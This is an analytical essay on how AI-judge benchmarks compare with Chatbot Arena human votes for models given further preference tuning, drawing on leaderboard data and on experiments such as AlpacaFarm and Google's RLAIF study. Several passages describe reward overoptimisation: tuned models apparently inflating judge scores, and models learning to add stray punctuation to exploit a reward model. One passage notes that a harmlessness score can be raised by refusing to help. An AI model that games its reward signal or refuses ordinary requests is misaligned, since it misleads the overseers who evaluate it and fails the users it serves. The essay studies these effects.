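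With GPT-4 as judge, Starling Beta scored 8.12 on MT-Bench. OpenChat scored 7.8, according to an old Arena model list in tianle-li-nexusflow's *arena-hard-leaderboard-fix*, a proposed change to the site's code. MT-Bench uses scores rather than win rates, so this gain of 0.32 can't be converted directly into Arena points.

The ten-place climb that Lambert reported in spring 2024 held up. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of Arena's table for 12 June 2025, lists Starling Beta at 1132 points and OpenChat at 1105, a gain of 27 points with an error of about 6. This is the largest gain of the three. Interconnects attributed it partly to longer answers that human raters found helpful. The style-controlled ranks, which adjust for length and formatting, fit this account, with OpenChat 138th and Starling Beta 143rd. Five places mean little in that part of the table, so the safest reading is that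 style control removes Starling Beta's lead rather than reversing it.

An earlier version, Starling Alpha, allows a similar comparison. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, tuned it from the original OpenChat 3.5. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, its MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 88.5% to 92.0%. This was the first version of AlpacaEval, which had a weaker reference model and no length correction. The win rates imply a gain of 69 rating points. In human votes, the gain was 12 points with an error of about 8, so it is barely distinguishable from noise. Style control again reverses the order, putting OpenChat 3.5 ahead.

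The two Starling models gained nearly the same amount on MT-Bench, 0.28 and 0.32, but the second gained about twice as much as the first with human voters. An MT-Bench gain of this size is evidently a poor predictor of how much people will notice.

### More pairs, including one from 2025

Nexusflow also made two larger models, Athene-70B and Athene-V2-Chat, by tuning Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, respectively. In the March 2025 table, Athene-V2-Chat has 1275 points and its starting model has 1257, a gain of 18 points from human votes. In Arena's Arena-Hard data, the judge's average verdict on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.716 for Athene-V2-Chat and 0.668 for its starting model. If we treat these averages as win rates, they imply a gain of 39 points. The two gains are much closer than for the other models, but the match probably looks better than it should, because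 the judge's average counts narrow wins for less than full wins, which makes the implied gain smaller.

| Tuned model | Benchmark | Before and after | Gain implied by judge | Gain with voters | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | AlpacaEval 2 | 38.1%, 57.6% | 138 | 20 | 15% |
| Nemotron-70B | Arena-Hard | 55.7, 85.0 | 262 | 20 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 51.1%, 72.4% | 160 | 24 | 15% |
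| Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO | Arena-Hard | 40.8, 59.1 | 129 | 24 | 19% |
| Starling Alpha | AlpacaEval 1 | 88.5%, 92.0% | 69 | 12 | 17% |
| Starling Beta | MT-Bench | 7.8, 8.12 | No conversion | 27 | – |
| Athene-V2-Chat | Arena-Hard, average verdict | 0.668, 0.716 | 39 | 18 | 46% |

Extra tuning raised Athene-70B's Arena score by 44 points, from 1206 to 1250. Tuning an already tuned chat model further can therefore please people considerably more than it did in the three main cases, and Arena votes are sensitive enough to show the improvement. Athene-70B also keeps its lead under style control, ranking 50th against 68th. The SimPO model and Athene-V2-Chat also keep most of their lead in the rankings, unlike Nemotron-70B and the Starlings. For at least some of these models, voters were evidently responding to more than length and formatting.

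NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, from 2025, was 37 points ahead of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the March table, with an error of about 12 points. But NVIDIA had removed about 20 billion parameters and trained the model extensively on reasoning as well as on preferences, so the gain can't be credited to preference optimisation alone.

Few clean before-and-after pairs from 2025 and 2026 are public because the leading companies seldom release a model as it was before the final stages of tuning. The top models in the February 2026 table in Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* are proprietary ones from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Outsiders can vote on the finished versions but can't compare them with the earlier ones. The companies probably run these comparisons themselves.

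### Is a shortfall this large normal?

If AlpacaEval always exaggerated differences between models, a 15% share would not be evidence about tuning in particular. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family is a rough check, since their makers presumably trained them in similar ways. AlpacaEval gives Llama 3 70B a win rate of 34.4% and Llama 3 8B 26.0%, which implies a rating gap of 70 points. In June 2025 the Arena gap was 55 points, or 79% of that. For Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, AlpacaEval implies a gap of 9 points, while the Arena gap was 20.

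So voters confirm far more of the AlpacaEval differences due to model size than of those due to an extra round of tuning. We would expect this if tuning had picked up features that raise judge scores but that people don't prefer. The contrast also makes ties and careless voters even less plausible as explanations, because they affect every pair on Arena. The prompts may still explain some of it. Larger models probably help most with difficult requests, and AlpacaEval has few of these, so it may understate the benefit of size while fully reflecting improvements in everyday answers.

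Arena-Hard gives weaker evidence. It implies a 102-point gap between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, but human votes confirmed only 20% of that gap, even though no special tuning was involved. For the SimPO model, the share was 19%, so its shortfall could come entirely from Arena-Hard's stretched scale. Nemotron-70B's share was only 8%, so the judge does seem to have favored that model by more than the scale explains.

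Two comparisons by size are weak evidence of what is normal, but they make it hard to dismiss the AlpacaEval shortfalls as an artefact of the conversion.

### Looking for a tuned model that lost votes

None of these tuned models fell below its starting model in the unadjusted votes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 comes closest to rising with AI judges while falling with people. It scored higher than the March version on MT-Bench (9.18 against 8.96), but Arena voters liked it less. Its deficit in the votes had narrowed from 49 points to 23 by March 2025, but style control doesn't reverse the order.

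This pair is weak evidence of overfitting to a judge. OpenAI has not explained in detail how it changed the model, and it may have given up some conversational quality for something else, such as speed or more reliable use of software tools. The 0.22 difference on MT-Bench could also be noise, particularly when GPT-4 is grading GPT-4. The pair does show that an update can lose human votes without scoring lower on a judge-graded benchmark.

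The lack of a clearer case offers limited reassurance, because these models are not a random sample. The June 2025 Arena table includes none of the four models that Lambert singled out, so it has no human votes on the releases that looked most suspicious. Meng and colleagues also tuned a Llama 3 8B model, raising its AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0% to 44.7%, but the only Princeton model in the table is their Gemma model, which scored highest with judges.

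Selection could bias the results in either direction. Developers are likely to submit the models with the highest judge scores, and those scores are the most likely to be inflated, so the typical shortfall may be smaller than 85%. But developers have little reason to submit a model they find people dislike, so those failures would be missing from the results. Some companies have also tested several private versions on Arena and published only the best, which inflates the gain in human votes.

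### Why places are a poor measure

Announcements usually report ranks, which depend on how many other models have similar scores. Voters put the SimPO model 24 points ahead of its starting model in both March and June 2025, but the gap in rank was 16 places in March and 18 in June. Meng and colleagues had reported a gap of 11 places in September 2024. A reader who saw only the ranks might think the model's advantage had grown.

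A model's rank also falls as higher-scoring models join the table. Arena's model list grew from about 145 entries in early August 2024 to about 194 in late October, according to the files in tianle-li-nexusflow's proposed change. Nemotron-70B ranked 9th that October, 33rd in March 2025 and 49th in June, although its score went from 1267 to 1268 and then to 1282. The final 14-point rise reflects a shift in the whole scale rather than an improvement, as the score of the model it was trained from rose by 13 points over the same months.

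Ranks also depend on uncertainty. Arena ranks a model by counting only the models that are clearly ahead of it, so a model with few votes and a wide error range can rank above one with a higher score. In March 2025, Nemotron-70B was 33rd with 1268 points, just above OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which was 34th with 1272. NVIDIA's ninth place fairly described where its model stood at the time, but it didn't reliably show how much the tuning had helped.

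Score differences avoid most of these problems, as long as both scores come from the same table. Repeating the comparison at a later date can add little evidence. Nemotron-70B had 7,579 votes in March 2025 and 7,577 in June, so the stable gap between it and its starting model reflects essentially the same votes rather than a second test. Arena now publishes its past leaderboards by date, with and without style control, which makes it easy to extend these comparisons to any other pair of models that voters have rated.

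All of these starting models had already been post-trained, so the results show only what one more round of tuning adds to a working chat model. The first round almost certainly produces a much larger improvement for people, and the shares in the table shouldn't be applied to it.

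## Judge rankings and human rankings across whole leaderboards

AlpacaEval ranks dozens of models in almost the same order as Chatbot Arena, even though it exaggerated the gains of Nemotron-70B and the SimPO model nearly sevenfold. Developers rely heavily on that agreement. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) and *RainbowPO* (2024) propose new tuning methods and cite AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena. Xu, Gaur and colleagues write in *The Progress Illusion* (2025) that over 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation report only AlpacaEval results.

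### What the published correlations cover

The best-known figures use two different correlation coefficients. Spearman's compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between models. Pearson's compares the scores themselves and equals 1 only when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line.

The 0.98 is a Spearman correlation over 38 models. Dubois and colleagues chose a rank correlation because win rates don't rise in a straight line with Arena scores. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 Turbo marks each answer from 1 to 10 using a checklist written for that request. The paper's widely quoted figures, 0.95 for WildBench and 0.91 for Arena-Hard, are Pearson correlations over only six top models. Arena-Hard's developers reported a Spearman correlation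 of 0.93 over 20 models. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, reported lower figures from nine models.

| Benchmark | Computed by | Coefficient | Models | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Dubois and colleagues | Spearman | 38 | 0.98 |
| | Li and colleagues | Spearman | 20 | 0.92 |
| | *Auto-Arena* | Spearman | 9 | 0.82 |
| | Lin and colleagues | Pearson | 6 | 0.89 |
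| Arena-Hard | Li and colleagues | Spearman | 20 | 0.93 |
| | *Auto-Arena* | Spearman | 9 | 0.86 |
| | Lin and colleagues | Pearson | 6 | 0.91 |
| WildBench | Lin and colleagues | Pearson | 6 | 0.95 |

Small differences between these numbers mean little. When Lin and colleagues used 14 models instead of six, length-controlled AlpacaEval had a slightly higher Pearson correlation than WildBench, and Arena-Hard had a higher Spearman correlation than both. But all the correlations are high, so these benchmarks clearly can tell strong models from weak ones. Average answer length, a much simpler measure, has a Pearson correlation of only 0.55 with Arena scores over the same 14 models.

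A correlation of 0.98 still leaves room for a badly overrated model. For n models, Spearman's coefficient is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n³ − n)

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With 38 models, a judge could put one model 13 places too high, push 13 others down by one place each, and still score 0.98. A rank correlation also can't detect exaggeration. If a judge stretched every gap between models sevenfold, the ranking would stay the same and the coefficient would be 1. So there is no contradiction between AlpacaEval's excellent correlation and the small share of its measured gains that voters confirmed.

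### Agreement on close pairs

Xu and colleagues object that the models in these comparisons are too different from one another. Almost any judge can rank GPT-4o above a 2-billion-parameter model, but a developer usually wants to compare two versions of the same model. To see how judges do on that harder problem, they used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs. A pair is concordant if the judge and the voters put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they don't. Without ties,

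τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings order every pair the same way, and 0 means they match on half the pairs, as coin flips would on average. Xu and colleagues computed tau on all pairs, then only on pairs whose judge scores differ by less than a set margin, a restriction they borrowed from research on automatic scoring of text summaries. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, they set the main margin at 2 points, which they say is the average improvement reported in recent papers.

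| | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 | Under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2, no length control | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the judge and the voters agree on about 93% of all model pairs but only 60% of pairs less than 2 points apart. On Arena-Hard, agreement falls from 89% to 60%. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, tau falls from 0.788 to 0.349 when the margin is 0.5 points.

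Five invented models show how a high overall tau can hide this.

| Model | Judge's win rate | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1250 |
| B | 59% | 1260 |
| C | 40% | 1180 |
| D | 39% | 1170 |
| E | 15% | 1050 |

There are ten pairs, and the judge and the voters disagree only about A and B, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Only two pairs are within 2 points of each other, and the judge agrees with the voters on C and D but not on A and B, so tau for the close pairs is 0. The overall tau of 0.8 comes entirely from the eight easy pairs, and agreement on those doesn't help a developer tell whether A improves on B.

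This is a serious problem for papers that claim a gain of one or two points, but it matters much less for the tuned models in the previous section. Nemotron-70B and the SimPO model each gained about 20 points on AlpacaEval, far outside the range where the ordering becomes unreliable. The judge was right that these models improved but wrong about how much, and tau doesn't capture that error because it measures only direction.

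### The effect of the reference model

AlpacaEval compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo, and Xu and colleagues suspected that this makes close models harder to tell apart. If GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than two test models, it beats both on nearly every prompt, so both score close to zero even if one is clearly better than the other.

They first tested this using only human votes. From a public set of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, they took the ten models that appeared most often. For each of the ten, they ranked the other models using only the votes that compared them with it. The resulting rankings had a tau of 0.40 to 0.58 with Arena's official ranking. The worst of the ten references was GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval uses as its reference.

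Some of this disagreement must be noise, because each ranking uses only a small share of the votes. GPT-4 Turbo appeared in 7,387 votes, or about 117 for each possible opponent, so a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. But noise can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo came last, since it had more votes than any of the other nine references.

Xu and colleagues then reran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 different references, grouped into four tiers by Arena score. In every tier, average tau was between 0.71 and 0.75 over all pairs, but between −0.01 and 0.14 for pairs within 2 points. Drawing the reference at random from several tiers, at the same total cost, didn't consistently help either. A better reference model might help in particular cases, but on this evidence it won't make AlpacaEval reliable for detecting small gains.

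WildBench's pairwise version averages the results against three references. Among models scoring within 2 points of each other, Xu and colleagues report a tau of 0.455 for the average and 0 or less for each reference alone, and conclude that averaging helps. However, only 11 pairs are that close in the scores they list for the 21 models. The judge and voters agree on eight of these pairs and disagree on three. If one of those eight had gone the other way, tau would have been 0.27. The AlpacaEval results presumably rest on more pairs because there are more models, but the published table gives neither pair counts nor margins of error.

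### How much of the drop is noise?

Narrowing the range of models lowers any correlation between judge and human rankings, so low agreement on close pairs is not necessarily evidence against AI judges. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability well in the general population but much less well among professionals, even though height is no less useful to them.

A rough calculation shows how far tau should fall for this reason alone. Suppose a model's judge score depends on its human score plus an error, and that both scores and errors are normally distributed. Kendall's tau then determines the ordinary correlation r through

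τ = (2/π) · arcsin(r)

A tau of 0.869 corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.98. The length-controlled AlpacaEval scores that Lin and colleagues list have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the error has a standard deviation of about 3 points. An error that size hardly matters when two models are 30 points apart, but it often reverses the order of two models that are 1 point apart. For pairs within 10 points, the predicted tau is 0.64 and the observed tau was 0.730. The predicted and observed values are 0.41 and 0.517 for pairs within 5 points, and 0.18 and 0.196 for pairs within 2.

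AlpacaEval therefore does about as well on close pairs as its overall record implies, or slightly better. The same calculation for Arena-Hard predicts a tau of about 0.07 for pairs within 2 points, lower than the 0.207 that Xu and colleagues found. They are right that small gains on these benchmarks are unreliable, but the drop in tau tells us little about judges beyond what the overall figure already did. It doesn't show whether the 3-point error is random or comes from a judge's bias toward certain models, because either would produce the same drop.

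Some of the error comes from the human votes. Among the 20 models that Li and colleagues compared, only 85.8% of pairs had Arena scores whose confidence intervals didn't overlap. For the remaining pairs, the votes don't establish which model people prefer, so a judge's ranking can't be marked wrong. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted only pairs that voters had clearly separated. It selected close pairs by Arena score rather than judge score, and agreement still declined sharply, so noisy votes don't explain all of the error.

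The judge's scores are noisy too. MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of Li and colleagues' model pairs with confidence, so noise is enough to explain its trouble with close models. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a typical win rate has a standard error of at most about 1.6 points. That would account for roughly a quarter of the variance of a 3-point error. The rest probably comes from differences between AlpacaEval's prompts and Arena visitors' prompts, and from real differences between the judge's preferences and people's.

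### Evidence that some errors are systematic

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five AI judges the same prompts and answers that human voters had seen in 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models. Tau between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for both Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

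Even a tau of 0.17 doesn't prove bias with so few models. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with voters at random, as often as the real judges did. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. They found bias only when they checked which developers' models the errors favored. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher on average than voters did. All five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did.

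On 23 pairs where voters had a fairly clear favourite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reliably picked that favourite in 22 with only 25 verdicts per pair. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to do so on eight pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16, even with the largest samples tested (at most 100 verdicts). These failures are further evidence of bias, because collecting more verdicts reduces noise but not bias. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so it may be a better judge in normal use.

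*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also found biased win rates when AI judges graded Arena data, and reduced the bias by using a tenth of the human labels for calibration. Such bias can arise even when the judge doesn't favour any model's style. A judge that makes random mistakes pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it underrates good models and overrates bad ones.

### Do tuned models sit above the line?

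Overfitting to the judge should leave a more specific pattern than low agreement between judge and human rankings. On a plot of judge score against Arena score, random errors scatter models on both sides of the fitted line. If tuning trains models to produce answers that the judge rates highly and people don't, tuned models should sit above the line as a group, and further above it than their starting models.

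No published analysis appears to have tested whether AI judges overrate tuned models as a group. The closest is *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), which had 48 judges, including eight reward models, score answers to Arena-Hard's prompts. For the 59 models that also had human votes, it compared each judge's win rates with the voters', after correcting for some judges' tendency to exaggerate the gaps between models. Most judges strongly overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Most underrated the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 27th with voters and had a median rank of 38th with the judges.

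Athene-70B is a tuned model, so the judges' overrating of it is consistent with overfitting. But voters put it 44 points ahead of its starting model, so the judges overrated a real improvement. It is also only one model, and all 48 judges read the same 500 answers. If Athene-70B happened to do unusually well on those prompts, every judge would have overrated it.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) includes a small leaderboard check on Vicuna, a family of models that it treats as students of GPT-4. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Arena, a total of four places, which is too few to support a conclusion. The paper also tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers that people had already judged, each with one answer from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's mistakes favoured these models over their opponents by 17.8 percentage points. This result is more informative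 because it is direct evidence that a judge's errors can favour models trained on the output of related models, although the models here had learned from example answers rather than from preference optimisation.

When Dubois and colleagues added length control to AlpacaEval, the biggest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so the ranking as a whole moved closer to the voters'. Before the correction, the judge had probably scored some tuned models higher than their Arena ratings would predict because of their long answers. The results don't show whether this was still true afterward.

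Lin and colleagues list both a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate and an Arena score for 17 models, which allows a rough version of the missing test. With the win rates converted to the Arena scale, a line through these models rises by about 1.8 judge points for each Arena point. AlpacaEval therefore exaggerates differences between models in general, which makes the shortfalls in the previous section look a little less damning. But tuning raised the judge scores of the SimPO model and Nemotron-70B far more than this line predicts. The SimPO model gained 24 points with voters, which should correspond to about 42 judge points, but it gained 160. For Nemotron-70B, the line predicts a gain of 35 judge points, and the actual gain was 138.

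Both models are known partly for their high judge scores. A less selective check uses WildBench's pairwise scores for the 21 models that Xu and colleagues list. Developers made three of these, Starling Beta, Tulu 2 70B and a version of Mixtral called Nous Hermes 2, by taking another organisation's open model and tuning it further with DPO or AI feedback. These three sit 5.7, 1.2 and 6.5 points above the best-fitting line, respectively. But a typical model is 7 or 8 points above or below the line, and all three would land above it by chance one time in eight.

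WildBench also offers some evidence that AlpacaEval's prompts are partly responsible. On AlpacaEval, the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B beats the ordinary Llama 3 70B 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench, which also uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, the smaller model loses 53.9 to 60.4. Lin and colleagues found the two about level on information-seeking and creative requests, and attributed the discrepancy to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks as well as its judging prompt. At least some of the excess on AlpacaEval may therefore come from everyday prompts that small tuned models really do handle well.

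## Training experiments rated by people

Models on a leaderboard differ in many ways, so it is hard to trace a judge's error to any one step in their training. In an experiment, researchers can fix the starting model, the prompts and the training method, and change only whether people or an AI model supply the preferences. If Lambert's explanation is right, people should prefer a model trained on people's choices to one trained on an AI model's choices. Stanford's AlpacaFarm project and a team at Google both ran this comparison and got different results.

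### What AlpacaFarm's 0.98 correlation covers

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 example answers, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers labelled pairs for one dataset, and the 13 simulated annotators labelled pairs for another, with a quarter of their verdicts flipped. They then applied the same training methods to each dataset and measured the resulting models' win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003, an older GPT-3.5 model, on the 805 prompts that AlpacaEval later adopted.

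The best-known result is a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human rankings, or 0.94 without the models that the team evaluated but did not train. Each data point for a trained method involves two models, one trained on simulated labels and graded by simulated annotators, and the other trained on human labels and graded by people.

Only four preference-based methods have both results. In both rankings, PPO came first, followed by best-of-1024 sampling, then expert iteration (fine-tuning a model on its own best-of-n answers), then plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Two random rankings of four methods would match only one time in 24, so this is decent evidence that a team can choose a training method using cheap AI labels and then collect human labels for the final run. But we can't tell from the correlation whether people like a model trained on AI labels, because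 people didn't grade any such models in this comparison.

### How people rated the models trained on AI labels

A smaller experiment in the same paper does address this. The table shows win rates against Davinci003.

| Model | Graded by AI judges | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B before any post-training | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Starting model (after supervised fine-tuning) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
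| PPO on labels from the 13 simulated annotators, with flips | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | – | 50% |
| PPO on people's labels | – | 55.1% |

When AI judges rated the model, PPO on the simulated labels raised its win rate by 10 percentage points, or about 72 points on the Arena scale. When people rated it, the win rate went from 44% to 43%. Both figures probably describe the same model, since Dubois and colleagues call it their best PPO model from the simulation. If so, the gain did not appear in the human ratings.

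This result is cleaner than the shortfalls for Nemotron-70B and the SimPO model because people and AI judges graded answers to the same prompts, so a difference between AlpacaEval's prompts and Arena's cannot explain the gap. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain it, since the change measured by the judges and the change measured by people differ by 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5. But the drop measured by people is much too small to show that training made the model worse, and a true gain of two or three points is still possible. The result also comes from a single training run.

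GPT-4's labels, which came from a single prompt, worked much better. People gave the model trained on them a 50% win rate, 6 percentage points above the starting model. Training on people's labels added 11 points, so GPT-4's labels produced a bit more than half as much improvement.

The comparison favours the human labels, though, because the crowdworkers who graded the models came from the same pool that had labelled the training pairs. The pool was 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, chosen partly for agreeing with the researchers' own preferences. A model trained on their choices could learn their tastes and get higher grades for it, just as a model can overfit to an AI judge. Some of the 5-point advantage over GPT-4's labels may come from this.

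In the first two rows of the table, supervised fine-tuning gained about 420 points on the Arena scale when people rated it but only about 260 when AI judges did. The judges undervalued this first step of post-training and overvalued the second, so they were not just exaggerating every improvement.

### Why a noisier judge led to overoptimisation

Dubois and colleagues also pushed each method harder, by running PPO for longer or drawing more answers for best-of-n. With human labels and human graders, the win rate rose and then fell, which is overoptimisation. The same happened with the simulated annotators. But when one GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the grades, the win rate kept rising, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results.

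Noise in the labels explains most of the difference. The researchers measured how often a single verdict disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the simulated annotators with flips, and 10% for GPT-4, which ran with its randomness set to zero. A reward model trained on inconsistent labels makes more errors, and harder optimisation exploits them.

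To check this, the team tested two features of the simulation separately: variety among the annotators and flipped labels. Thirteen annotators without flipped labels produced no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. Flipped labels produced it even with a single GPT-4 prompt, and variety among the annotators made it stronger.

A short calculation shows how damaging the flips are. The 13 annotators agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time. After a quarter of the verdicts flip, agreement falls to

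0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 57.5%

Random guessing would give 50%, so flipping labels cut the annotators' advantage over chance from 15 points to 7.5. This halved the signal but left the sampling noise about the same, so a developer would need roughly four times as many labels to learn the same thing. The 10,000 labels were therefore about as informative as 2,500 would have been without flipping.

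AlpacaFarm is a poor guide to how developers' AI labels normally perform, because the researchers deliberately flipped 25% of the labels, which few developers would do. They describe a trade-off in which imitating human annotators more faithfully produces a worse model. They chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimisation. The experiment shows that this much noise is enough to cause overoptimisation, but it doesn't prove that noise is why the models trained on human labels declined.

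Noise also can't fully explain why people saw no gain from the simulated labels. Randomly flipped labels should shrink the gain in both human and AI ratings, yet the AI ratings still rose by 10 points. The AI judges must have given credit for something people didn't like, or failed to penalize a flaw that people noticed. PPO also lengthened answers when trained on human labels, and people liked those models, so longer answers may not explain the difference, though they are an obvious candidate.

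GPT-4's steadily rising curve has a different weakness. The same GPT-4 prompt labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so the curve would look the same whether people liked the later models more or less. The human rating of 50% is for a model at step 30 of PPO training, so we can't infer from it how people would have rated a model trained for much longer.

### Google's comparison of AI and human labels

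*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the same process using AI feedback (RLAIF). The team used a small Google PaLM 2 model as the chat model and a large one to label preferences. The answer pairs came from public datasets that people had already labelled, so each pair could have both a human and an AI label. The team trained one reward model on each kind of label and tuned the chat model against each reward model.

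Evaluators then ranked the answers without seeing any AI verdicts. In the table, the "length-adjusted" win rate is the one a regression predicts for answers of equal length.

| Comparison, judged by people | Reddit summaries | Length-adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
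| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On two tasks, people preferred the tuned models to the starting model by a wide margin, and whether the training labels came from an AI model or from people made almost no difference. On a third task, evaluators marked whether each reply to a risky request was harmless. They rated replies harmless 88% of the time for the model trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels, and 64% for the starting model. However, a model can score well on this measure by refusing to help.

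This is the best evidence from human raters against the idea that AI labels necessarily teach a model things people don't want. The comparison is also fairer than AlpacaFarm's in one respect, because neither model had trained on its graders' preferences. The human labels came from older OpenAI and Anthropic datasets rather than from the project's own evaluators, which may be why they lost their advantage. The tasks are also narrower than AlpacaFarm's. A Reddit summary is short, and people can agree fairly well on whether it covers the post.

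The result is somewhat surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels. On held-out pairs of summaries, the AI-labelled model picked the summary that people preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the human-labelled model. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model's accuracy may not fully reflect how well it trains a chat model. The human-labelled models also had an advantage in this test because the held-out pairs came from the same datasets as their training data.

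Several choices probably limited overoptimisation. The team took four high-reward versions of each model, had an AI judge compare them with the starting model, read about a dozen answers from each, and picked the version that looked best. Both kinds of tuned model had also started adding stray full stops and spaces to the ends of summaries, which the team suspected exploited the reward model. The team deleted these before evaluators saw the summaries. Some summaries from the model trained on AI labels also ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original post had asked no such question. One would expect this kind of quirk from mild overfitting, but a blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference in quality between the models trained on AI and human labels.

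The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out of the main results because neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement over the starting model after the length correction. The reported win rates therefore somewhat overstate the benefit of preference training in general, though not of AI labels in particular.

Lee and colleagues used an AI judge to help choose the final models but don't report its win rates. People saw a real gain, but without those win rates we can't tell whether the judge rated the gain higher than people did. Fully testing Lambert's explanation would also require an AI judge's ratings of the two tuned models.

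### When the judge scores answers during training

The experiments so far used AI preferences to train a separate reward model. Having an LLM judge score each new answer directly seems riskier, because the chat model can keep adjusting to the judge. But a reward model learns from the starting model's answers and may become unreliable as training changes the chat model's answers, while a prompted judge can assess whatever the chat model currently writes.

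Lee and colleagues also tested this by asking the small PaLM 2 model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If the model put half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score was 7.5. They rescaled the score to run from −1 to 1, which turns 7.5 into about 0.44, and used it as the reward.

People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, or 65% after the length adjustment. They also preferred the summaries 60% to 40% over those from a model trained on the same small judge's preferences through a reward model, so using the judge directly worked better, at least with this amount of training. Yet the judge was not good at labelling summaries. It agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of cases it favoured the same position when the researchers swapped the order of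 the answers.

In the dialogue version of this experiment, the judge and the starting model were the same model, and people preferred the tuned version 66% of the time. No stronger teacher was involved, so the result helps answer an objection to AI feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found that the gains from such feedback came almost entirely from fine-tuning on examples written by a weaker model than the one giving the feedback. If so, developers could get the benefit by fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers and skipping the feedback. The objection may well apply to many other projects, especially those that used GPT-4 to improve models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers.

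In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an online version of DPO that uses an LLM judge during training. For each prompt, the current version of the chat model writes two answers, the judge picks the better one, and the chat model is then trained on that pair. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models. In human evaluations on several tasks, the online version beat both ordinary DPO and RLHF.

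This result matters because people preferred the trained model to the alternatives even though it learned directly from an AI annotator's judgments of its latest answers, with no reward model in between. Rewriting the annotator's instructions also changed what the chat model learned. This should help with overfitting, since a developer who notices that answers are getting long-winded can instruct the annotator to stop rewarding length. A follow-up, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reports a further improvement over online AI feedback, but the evidence it highlights comes from GPT-4 Turbo and MT-Bench.

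Both an AI judge and people have rated self-rewarding models. GPT-4 compared each version with the fine-tuned baseline on 256 prompts. The second version won 49.2% of comparisons and lost 14.5%, and the third won 62.5% and lost 9.8%. If ties count as half a win, the win rates are about 67% and 76%, equivalent to leads of roughly 125 and 205 points on the Arena scale.

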